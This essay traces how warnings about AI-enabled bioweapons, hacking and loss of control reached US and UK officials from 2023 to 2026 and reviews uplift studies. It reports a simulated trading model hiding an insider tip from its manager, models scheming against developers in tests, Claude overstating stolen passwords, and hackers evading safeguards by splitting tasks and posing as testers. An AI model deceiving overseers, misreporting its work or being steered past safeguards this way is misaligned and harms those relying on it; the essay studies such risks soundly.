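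The Star reported that the executive branch lost several senior biosecurity specialists in 2025, including the National Security Council's leading scientist, and had not replaced them by April 2026. Federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half. A White House official responded that some staff at the council and several agencies still worked on biodefense. By August 2026 the administration was trying to restore what it had cut, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

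### Esvelt's class at MIT

Esvelt also supplied the best-known public evidence for the warning. In June 2023, he and colleagues including Emily Soice published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a short paper on a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training investigated whether chatbots could help someone cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named several candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain them.

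The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, and none of the students tried to carry out the advice. It was therefore evidence only of what chatbots would tell people, which is one part of uplift. Others who repeated the result tended to leave out these limits. Bengio told senators in July that non-experts had coaxed GPT-4 into giving such advice. In December, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) cited the MIT students as proof of how easily people could get detailed guidance despite the developers' safeguards.

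### The warning in London

The British government heard about weapons and loss of control in the same few weeks, often from the same people. On May 24, 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Downing Street said in a statement afterward that they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

On June 5, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was advising Sunak on AI, gave an interview to the broadcaster TalkTV. He said that people could already use AI to create recipes for bioweapons or to launch large-scale cyberattacks. Asked about the extinction statement, he described the danger of creating what would amount to a new species more intelligent than humans. He thought governments had about two years to set up a framework for controlling and regulating very large models. Headlines presented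 this as a prediction that AI could kill many people within two years, and Clifford objected that they did not reflect his views. He treated misuse as the present danger and loss of control as the later one, as Amodei did in Washington the following month.

Sunak's government had already promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June it chose Ian Hogarth, another investor, as chair. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". His public alarm about superhuman AI evidently did not disqualify him from running the government's main body on the subject, but his appointment does not show that the alarm helped, since he was also well connected in British technology.

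The taskforce's advisory board, announced in September, brought the two concerns together. It included Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher. It also included Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. The taskforce's first outside partners included Trail of Bits, a computer-security company, and ARC Evals, which tested whether models could act autonomously in dangerous ways.

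The government kept both concerns when it planned the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for November. The two kinds of risk it set out for discussion were misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, and loss of control. In late October it published three papers.

- The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023) covered harms to society, misuse and loss of control. Under loss of control, the department distinguished people handing decisions to misaligned systems from systems actively reducing human control.
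- *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* (2023), which drew on intelligence sources, contained the judgment that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones.
- The Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) looked as far as 2030. Its analysts found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from misaligned or poorly controlled systems, and noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely.

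In a speech on October 26, Sunak began with the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, terrorists and criminals. He then turned to loss of control, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over. His ranking matters less than the fact that a prime minister raised loss of control at all, five months after the extinction statement.

British officials also saw demonstrations of both misuse and misalignment. Russell later told the Senate that at Bletchley, a member of the new AI Safety Institute showed a language model running a phishing attack on a fictional Harvard student. The model sent the student a letter about unpaid fees, with a link to a fake login page designed to steal passwords. The summit audience also saw work by Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception. A model acting as a stock trader in a simulated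 firm used an illegal insider tip and then hid the tip from its manager. This was an example of misalignment because nobody had told the model to deceive anyone.

### Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, argued that committee hearings were too slow for AI and promised a series of "Insight Forums" instead. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists national security and "guarding against doomsday scenarios" as separate topics from the start. Schumer held both forums on December 6, with "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in the morning. His office published written statements from 15 of that session's participants in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*.

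Casagrande, one of them, kept to the misuse of biology and discussed neither alignment nor machines escaping control. He reported a first attempt to measure uplift, which RAND had run with Gryphon's help. Teams of similar experience planned a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The teams with a model did significantly better on the operational side of their plans, but not on the scientific side. Casagrande called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, and said a major shortcoming of the work so far was that no comparison had been large enough. Senators who read this got a more careful account than the officials who saw the box, at least as journalists later described that meeting.

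Security experts were divided on bioweapons, and Alexander Titus, formerly the Defense Department's principal director for biotechnology, criticized the same weakness more strongly. Every assessment he had seen indicated that models could pull together information useful to an attacker, and each time he had asked the testers how much of it was already on the internet. Titus (2023) wrote in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD* that, to his knowledge, nobody had made that comparison, but Casagrande described one the same day. Titus also described a doomsday scenario that he thought people rarely discussed, in which fear leads governments to restrict AI in biotechnology and patients die for lack of new drugs.

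The AI companies put misuse and autonomy side by side. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, listed four priority risks: personalized persuasion, cybersecurity, CBRN threats and "model autonomy". Anthropic sent its co-founder Jared Kaplan. Amodei had given biology its own section in July, but Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, mentioned bioweapons only once, as an example of deliberate misuse, next to models that cause destruction by acting against their designers' intent. He spent most of his statement on research into understanding and supervising AI systems. Anthropic evidently fitted its emphasis to the event, and was willing to discuss alignment with senators who had included the word in the event's title.

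Three participants argued at length that people might lose control of AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, added a case that combines misuse and loss of control, in which a person deliberately instructs a powerful AI system to make its own survival its main goal. He asked for a rule, like the one for new drugs, requiring developers to prove a potentially dangerous system safe before fully training and releasing it. He also asked for an off-switch that a regulator could trigger. Russell listed biological and cyber risks as problems of current systems, then turned to control, as he had in July.

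Malo Bourgon, chief executive of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the most direct case. He wrote that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, the most likely outcome was human extinction. He never mentioned biological weapons, but his remedies were largely national security measures. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) proposed a registry of advanced chips, stricter export controls and an alliance of countries that would agree not to build such systems until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. It also suggested that the new US AI Safety Institute could have the power to stop development if it found a "national security emergency" in companies' test results.

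Other participants rejected the premise of the session. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023), a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called "AI doomerism" the threat because it could lead to misguided rules. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023), from a technology-policy think tank, criticized claims about "God-like AI". Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, told senators that the best way to address theoretical future risks was to deal with the harms AI was already doing to Americans (Data & Society, 2023).

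Schumer gave loss of control more attention than misuse. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked whether AI could help create a deadly new pathogen or surpass the smartest humans. He then listed five issues he expected to come up, including superintelligent AI and systems interacting with less and less supervision, but not biological weapons. He also asked speakers to stop comparing AI to nuclear power and bioweapons. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) did not mention bioweapons, but said everyone could agree that alignment research was "key to decreasing existential risk" and that the federal government had a role in it.

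This is strong evidence that officials would hear about risks other than misuse. Schumer, the Senate's most powerful member, invited people to argue that humanity might lose control, and he later repeated part of their case. But his words committed nobody to anything, and his "all agree" overstated the consensus. According to Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*, attendees said the panel had split over how serious the risks were. The afternoon forum treated national security as a matter of competition. Attendees said it was more straightforward and concerned spending enough on AI to keep up with China. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) lists American leadership and investment in the defense AI industry as the first two points of consensus from that session.

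### Who carried the message

Casagrande and Esvelt had worked on biological risk since long before chatbots, and Esvelt had spent years warning lawmakers about synthetic biology. Neither came to the subject through AI-safety campaigning. They did have ties to the companies, as Anthropic had brought Gryphon into the work and Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gryphon was also looking for government business. In October 2023, *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023) presented the firm to the intelligence community's research agency as a recognized expert on threats from language models. Gryphon's interest in selling tests for the danger doesn't make the danger false, but it is a reason to want outside checks.

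Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, described how Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid the salaries of fellows who worked on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon also reported the foundation's links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics he interviewed believed the fellows were steering policymakers' attention toward speculative catastrophes and toward licensing rules that would benefit those companies.

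Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had co-written the 2019 essay on accidents, misuse and structure, replied that the program did not exist to advance its funders' policy priorities. In December, Bordelon reported in *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft the president's executive order on AI. His sources included a recording of an internal RAND meeting. RAND defended the independence of its advice.

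The grants, the placements and RAND's part in the drafting are well supported, but the claim that the money changed what officials believed is an inference. Outside groups have long paid for congressional fellows, and Bordelon himself reported that December that technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, were funding AI fellows through a scientific society. To show influence, a reporter would need something like a bill that changed after a fellow arrived, or a legislator who described being persuaded. The articles are even weaker evidence that the network replaced one fear with another, since the critics complained that it promoted talk of extinction too much.

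Much of the persuasion happened in private. The Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* mentions the first classified briefing for all senators devoted to AI, held in the summer of 2023, but its contents are secret. Axios (2023) described the Insight Forums as closed-door sessions, so the written statements show what participants prepared, but not what senators asked or which answers held their attention. The public does not know who else attended the April briefing, what they asked, or whether anyone raised loss of control.

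The surviving accounts probably overstate how much of the private talk was about bioweapons. A year later, a reporter could more easily reconstruct a weapons inspector's meeting with a box of test tubes than an hour spent explaining misalignment to the same officials.

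## Did the misuse warnings of 2023 hold up when they were tested?

It was easier to picture an experiment that would test the warnings about misuse than one that would test the warnings about loss of control. Researchers could give some volunteers a chatbot and the internet, give others only the internet, and compare how far each group got. Almost nobody had done this in 2023. The MIT class had no search-only group, Anthropic kept its data private, and professional scientists had assembled the test tubes that went to the White House.

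In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked every biological-risk citation in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source language models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. None of the citations supported the conclusion well. The best were statements by Anthropic about data outsiders could not see, and the rest led back to a single experiment without a control group. Some researchers who had tested an open model without a control group accepted the criticism as it applied to the models of the day, but they stood by their prediction that later models, which would know more and make up less, would help an attacker.

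### Two comparisons in January 2024

RAND published the first careful comparison of attack planning with and without a chatbot, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Fifteen teams of three researchers played groups planning a biological attack, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two unnamed chatbots, in their summer 2023 versions.

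Experts in biology and security scored every plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Because an attack needs both sound biology and sound operations, the researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a geometric mean of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

The main comparison covered 12 teams. Those with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. The judges did not consider any team's plan satisfactory.

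The chat logs help explain the result. One chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues also gave chatbots to three teams outside the main comparison. Two teams with little experience of biology or chatbots wrote the worst and third-worst plans. A team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards wrote the best one, but its members got their biology from published papers. They also skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. The makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

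In December 2023 Casagrande told senators about a preliminary RAND comparison in which teams with a model did significantly better on operations. If he meant this exercise, the advantage was uneven. In the published scores, teams with one chatbot matched or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios, but teams with the other did so in only two.

The exercise had so few teams that it could have revealed only a very large effect. It also tested chatbots with their safeguards on, so it did not measure what the underlying models knew. Walsh (2024) thought RAND may have overstated its result by announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the researchers had studied only planning. Mouton and colleagues were more careful in the report itself, noting that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

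The second, larger comparison was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). In it, 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students answered written questions about five stages of making and using a biological weapon. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the questions and the marking scheme, and its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

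GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and participants with GPT-4 did not finish faster. The biologists' gain may have been larger partly because they used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one. OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It called the uplift mild at most and noted that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

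These results counted against anyone who had told officials that chatbots were already giving amateurs something new. Matt Clifford may have been right in June 2023 that people could use AI to get recipes for bioweapons, but they could also get much of that information from a search engine. The results counted less against Amodei, whose warning was about 2025 and 2026. He had told senators that the models of the day filled in the difficult steps only incompletely and unreliably.

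### Models overtake virologists on paper

By 2025 the models had improved a great deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, had built the Virology Capabilities Test, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Its partners included MIT's Media Lab and the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Laboratory workers often learn this kind of troubleshooting from colleagues rather than from papers. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

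Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent, more than 94 percent of the virologists did. The scores are low partly because test-takers must pick every correct statement in a list. By 2026 the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists (Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*).

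A high score does not mean that a model can guide someone through making a weapon. One developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of virology knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end. The questions also come from experts, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognize a bad answer.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and computer exercises from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each under one condition. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a plausible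 range of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also outscored experts using only the internet on three of the four benchmarks for which the researchers had those experts' scores.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study's weaknesses are that ten people did all the written questions, some participants had experience in testing language models, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. But the effect is large, and the study made the comparison with search that critics had asked for in 2023. By mid-2025, people with little knowledge of biology could use AI to answer hard biology questions that they could not answer with a search engine.

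Experts also kept producing the kind of evidence that had impressed officials in 2023. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report on specialists whom AI companies hired to test their chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the newspaper that one chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan that he had not asked for. He found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real harm. Relman's account is vivid, but it has the same flaw as the box of test tubes, because an expert asked the questions and judged the answers, and nobody compared them with what a novice could find elsewhere.

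### Precautionary thresholds

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy listing dangerous capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. In 2025 both companies began treating their models as if they had reached the biological thresholds.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, traces OpenAI's warnings and the safeguards that followed. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully in creating known biological threats. In June, according to Fortune (2025), its head of safety systems expected some successors of o3 to reach the level the company calls High. In July OpenAI applied High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out multi-step research semi-autonomously, and described the decision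 as precautionary.

Anthropic ran small trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, with and without its models. It had decided that a score of 80 percent would signal a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. One employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent, although the average was below 80. The next major model, Claude Opus 4, gave outside testers more accurate and complete answers on some weapons-related subjects. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, it activated the next tier of protection, AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier trials of this kind had only about eight to ten participants.

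These decisions are weaker evidence than they seem. The companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. That was a reasonable basis for precaution, but the companies had not shown that a novice could use the models to make a weapon. Officials who cited a company's threshold as proof that the danger had arrived were treating the company's uncertainty as a finding. The companies were also judging their own models. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that December that federal law did not require developers to report their safety tests to the government.

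### The laboratory trial

None of this work showed whether AI helps people do hands-on laboratory work in biology. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous questions switched off.

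The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is a common laboratory tool. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

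The main measure, registered before the trial began, was completion of the three tasks at the core of the process. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

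Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after the trial, so the estimate is exploratory. The model used the results of each task to inform its estimates for the others, and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It estimated that people with AI would succeed about 1.42 times as often on a typical task of this kind. For example, if 20 of every 100 novices would complete a task using the internet, about 28 would complete it with AI.

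The 95 percent interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62. In the same example, between about 15 and 52 of every 100 novices would succeed with AI. AI might make people slightly worse at the task, make no difference, or more than double their chance of success. The model's estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly interprets the results as giving some confidence that there was not a large effect, with signs of modest help.

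People with AI got further into the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people using AI thought less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why the result does not settle the matter for later models

The trial was less sensitive than its designers had hoped. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, while experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent for the two groups. Given the internet group's actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists.

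The models are also out of date. Participants mostly used models released before the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current models could do. How much this matters depends on why the AI group failed. A model that knew more might not help much if novices failed because they lacked manual skill, but a more accurate model could change the result if they failed because the models gave them bad advice.

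In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong materials, and that 2026 models were more accurate. This supports the second explanation and is consistent with what Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told a journalist about answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". But the researchers did not test the 2026 models' advice in a laboratory. The improved advice is a reason to repeat the trial, but no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared.

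Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, makes the best argument for expecting AI to make little difference. Building a bioweapon takes many steps, and all of them have to succeed. Someone with a 50 percent chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1 percent chance of completing them all. Olvera thinks AI helps a good deal with planning and research, but most of the remaining steps are physical and depend on experience.

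The same arithmetic can also support the opposite conclusion. If AI multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.42, the trial's rough estimate for a typical task, each step would have a 71 percent chance and the whole sequence about 9 percent, more than ten times as high as before. If AI improved only one step, the whole sequence would rise to only about 1.1 percent. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial's core sequence, but with only nine successes in all, there could hardly have been. A modest average uplift can therefore be nearly harmless or very dangerous, depending on how many steps it applies to.

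People with more expertise than novices might also misuse AI, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk of bioterrorism depends on whom the tools help most. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students, though the biologists' model had weaker safeguards. Pannu told Congress about a benchmark on which leading models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots, and the researchers found that the models' code worked in a real laboratory. People who can have robots do the physical steps need less manual skill, and the trials so far provide little evidence about them.

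### Hacking

Evidence about cyberattacks could come from actual attacks, because attackers don't need a laboratory to use an AI system and the companies that run the systems can monitor their use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They got around the model's safeguards by dividing the work into innocent-looking pieces and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses.

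Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The report describes people using an AI system in a real attack, which no biology study has found. But it is one company's account of its own product, and outside researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details they would need to check it. The report also doesn't show how much the hackers gained from using Claude, because state-backed groups were breaking into organizations long before they had chatbots, and nobody knows what this group would have achieved without it.

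Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, built a simulated company network to test whether AI models could take it over. The attack required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the result applies more to poorly defended organizations than to well-defended ones.

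In September 2026 OpenAI gave a new model, GPT-6 Astra, its highest rating for cyber risk, Critical. The company's policy reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced the rating in *Path to Astra* and limited access to the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. As with the biological thresholds, the company was judging its own model. But its first High rating for biology had been a precaution, while in this case it moved within weeks from writing that it could not rule out the Critical level to assigning it. By then AI systems had also carried out attacks without being told to, which is a separate danger from misuse.

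### Amodei's forecast

The period Amodei's forecast covered, July 2025 to July 2026, is now over. He was right about knowledge, and if anything too cautious. Models were beating most virologists at troubleshooting experiments by April 2025, before that period began, and novices with AI were beating experts on several biology tests soon afterward. These results support his assumption that models would keep improving at the steps he was worried about, but they don't show that models can supply everything a weapon requires. The Virology Capabilities Test omits explicitly hazardous material, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a related benchmark focused on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, also measures knowledge of laboratory methods.

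The forecast about practical help remains unproven. The only large laboratory trial found no significant advantage for novices using AI, but it took place at the start of the period his forecast covered, with the models of that time. The trial is evidence against his other assumption, that a lack of knowledge holds attackers back, because participants in both groups could look up almost anything and more than 90 percent still failed to complete the core tasks. But the later finding that the models gave bad advice makes this uncertain too, because people who receive wrong information also lack knowledge. A co-author's reflections on the trial, published by METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI models, begin with the same problem. In early 2025, models were outperforming biology experts on benchmarks, but it was still unclear whether novices could use them to do laboratory work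 they could not otherwise do.

No one is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of AI. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own.

The absence of attacks is weaker evidence against the forecast than it may seem, because biological attacks were rare before chatbots. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, less than one a year, with a median death toll of zero. Even if AI made success several times more likely, a single year would probably still pass without a successful attack. Amodei was also warning about what would happen without safeguards, and the main American developers introduced some. But safeguards can't fully explain the absence of attacks. Most participants in the study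 by Zhang and colleagues got past them easily, and Amodei himself said in February 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating dangerous biological information.

The evidence supports the part of the 2023 warning about models' knowledge, but not yet the claim that they would put a biological weapon within an amateur's reach. Amodei said less about cyberattacks in his testimony, but by the end of his forecast period, hacking was the only one of the two dangers with a known real-world attack.

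## Do officials respond better to misuse than to loss of control?

One reason to expect officials to respond better to warnings about misuse than to warnings about loss of control is that misuse warnings are easier to test. Amodei gave two more in July 2023, when he told senators that the biological danger was nearer than the long-term dangers and easier to approach through policy.

### Why misuse might persuade

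*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) sets out in detail a policy built around a misuse example. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, proposed that AI developers adopt rules that share the same form. If a model has a particular dangerous capability, which he calls a tripwire, the developer must have particular protections in place, and must delay the model if those protections are not ready. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 and had since privately urged companies to adopt it. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

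Karnofsky's worked example is a weapon of mass destruction. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of making and releasing one. He describes this person as probably having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. Once a model could give such advice, its developer could release it only in ways that reliably kept a determined user from getting the advice. The developer would also have to store the model securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

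The example has a human culprit, and officials can picture how the danger grows. Few people can make such a weapon today, and fewer still would want to. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genetic sequence is public, though he notes that others might put the number lower. A model that worked as an expert adviser would give many more people that ability. Officials can follow this argument without believing anything unusual about machines, because the AI system in it does only what its user asks.

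Officials don't have to agree about timing either. Karnofsky calls whether major AI risks are imminent "a polarized topic" and offers the conditional rule as a compromise. People who expect the capability soon would expect the rule to bring in strong protections soon, while people who think it will never arrive would expect the rule to cost little more than some tests. Amodei had instead given senators a date to make the danger urgent. A conditional rule can't turn out wrong the way a forecast can, but it gives a busy legislator less reason to act this year.

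The rule works only if someone can tell when a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody could run the ideal test, in which amateurs would try to make and release a real weapon with and without the model. Testers could instead use a harmless pathogen, roughly as Active Site did in 2025. They could also have a human expert pose as a future AI system over a chat service, to learn which steps depend most on advice. The most common tests are cheap written ones, which can show that a weak model is still far from the tripwire.

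Three months later, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set out criteria for choosing tripwires. A capability should have a plausible way of causing harm, with a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion. Protecting against it should be hard enough to need preparation. It should also be described precisely enough to guide a test, and it should be something that might emerge fairly soon. To avoid speculation, he mostly considered abilities that some humans already have.

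These criteria are sensible, but they favor misuse risks. Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking and one concerns persuasion. Only the sixth, automating AI research, concerns AI systems acting autonomously. He also says developers would need to guard against AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. But he describes the science of detecting and controlling such behavior as young, and does not know when anyone will be able to do it reliably.

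Karnofsky uses weapons as an example and says that rules of the same form might cover AI systems that carry out dangerous tasks on their own. He never claims that officials would rather hear about misuse, and he warns that the most important risks may not be the ones getting attention.

Existing government offices also deal with biological weapons. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), published six days before Amodei testified to the Senate in July, describes a bill sponsored by a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber. The bill would have told the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the health department's emergency agency, to monitor how people could use AI to develop new pathogens and to report on the risks. The sponsors of an equivalent bill about loss of control would first have had to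 decide which agency would do the work.

Arms control offers precedents for acting on misuse, since most governments have banned biological weapons by treaty. Anthropic also modeled its safety levels loosely on the U.S. government's standards for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. People worried about loss of control cite arms control too. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), calls for agreements modeled on those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with inspections and sanctions. The comparison is harder to make for superintelligence, because the parties to a weapons treaty already agree that the weapon exists and roughly what it is.

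To take loss of control seriously, an official has to accept that a machine could work against its makers. García Martínez (2025), who briefed British parliamentarians for ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that some people assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme. She answers that it need only work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. This explanation doesn't require consciousness or malice, but it still involves a machine with goals, which may be what the listener doubts. Others think the technology is too weak to be dangerous. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". That doubt counts against misuse as well, since a system that weak would be little use to a terrorist.

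Some of the advantages misuse had in 2023 have since shrunk. By 2025, advocates had experiments on loss of control to show. García Martínez uses a video, under two minutes long, about tests in which models schemed against their developers. Apollo Research, which had demonstrated a simulated stock trader hiding its insider tip at the Bletchley Park summit, ran the tests and made the video. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo, sorts losses of control by severity. In a "bounded" case, containment is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible. An official could plan for such an event without first accepting that AI might cause human extinction.

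### The cost of an indirect message

García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* offers reasoning that counts against talking about bioweapons when one mainly fears loss of control, even if misuse has advantages as a topic. She argues that advocates who change their message to avoid upsetting someone lose the chance to convince that person of the real problem, and also lose the person's trust, because it eventually becomes obvious that they say different things to different people. She was writing mainly about talking to different political parties, but an advocate who swaps one danger for another runs the same risks. Her conclusion comes from experience rather than measurement, and she works for an organization committed to directness.

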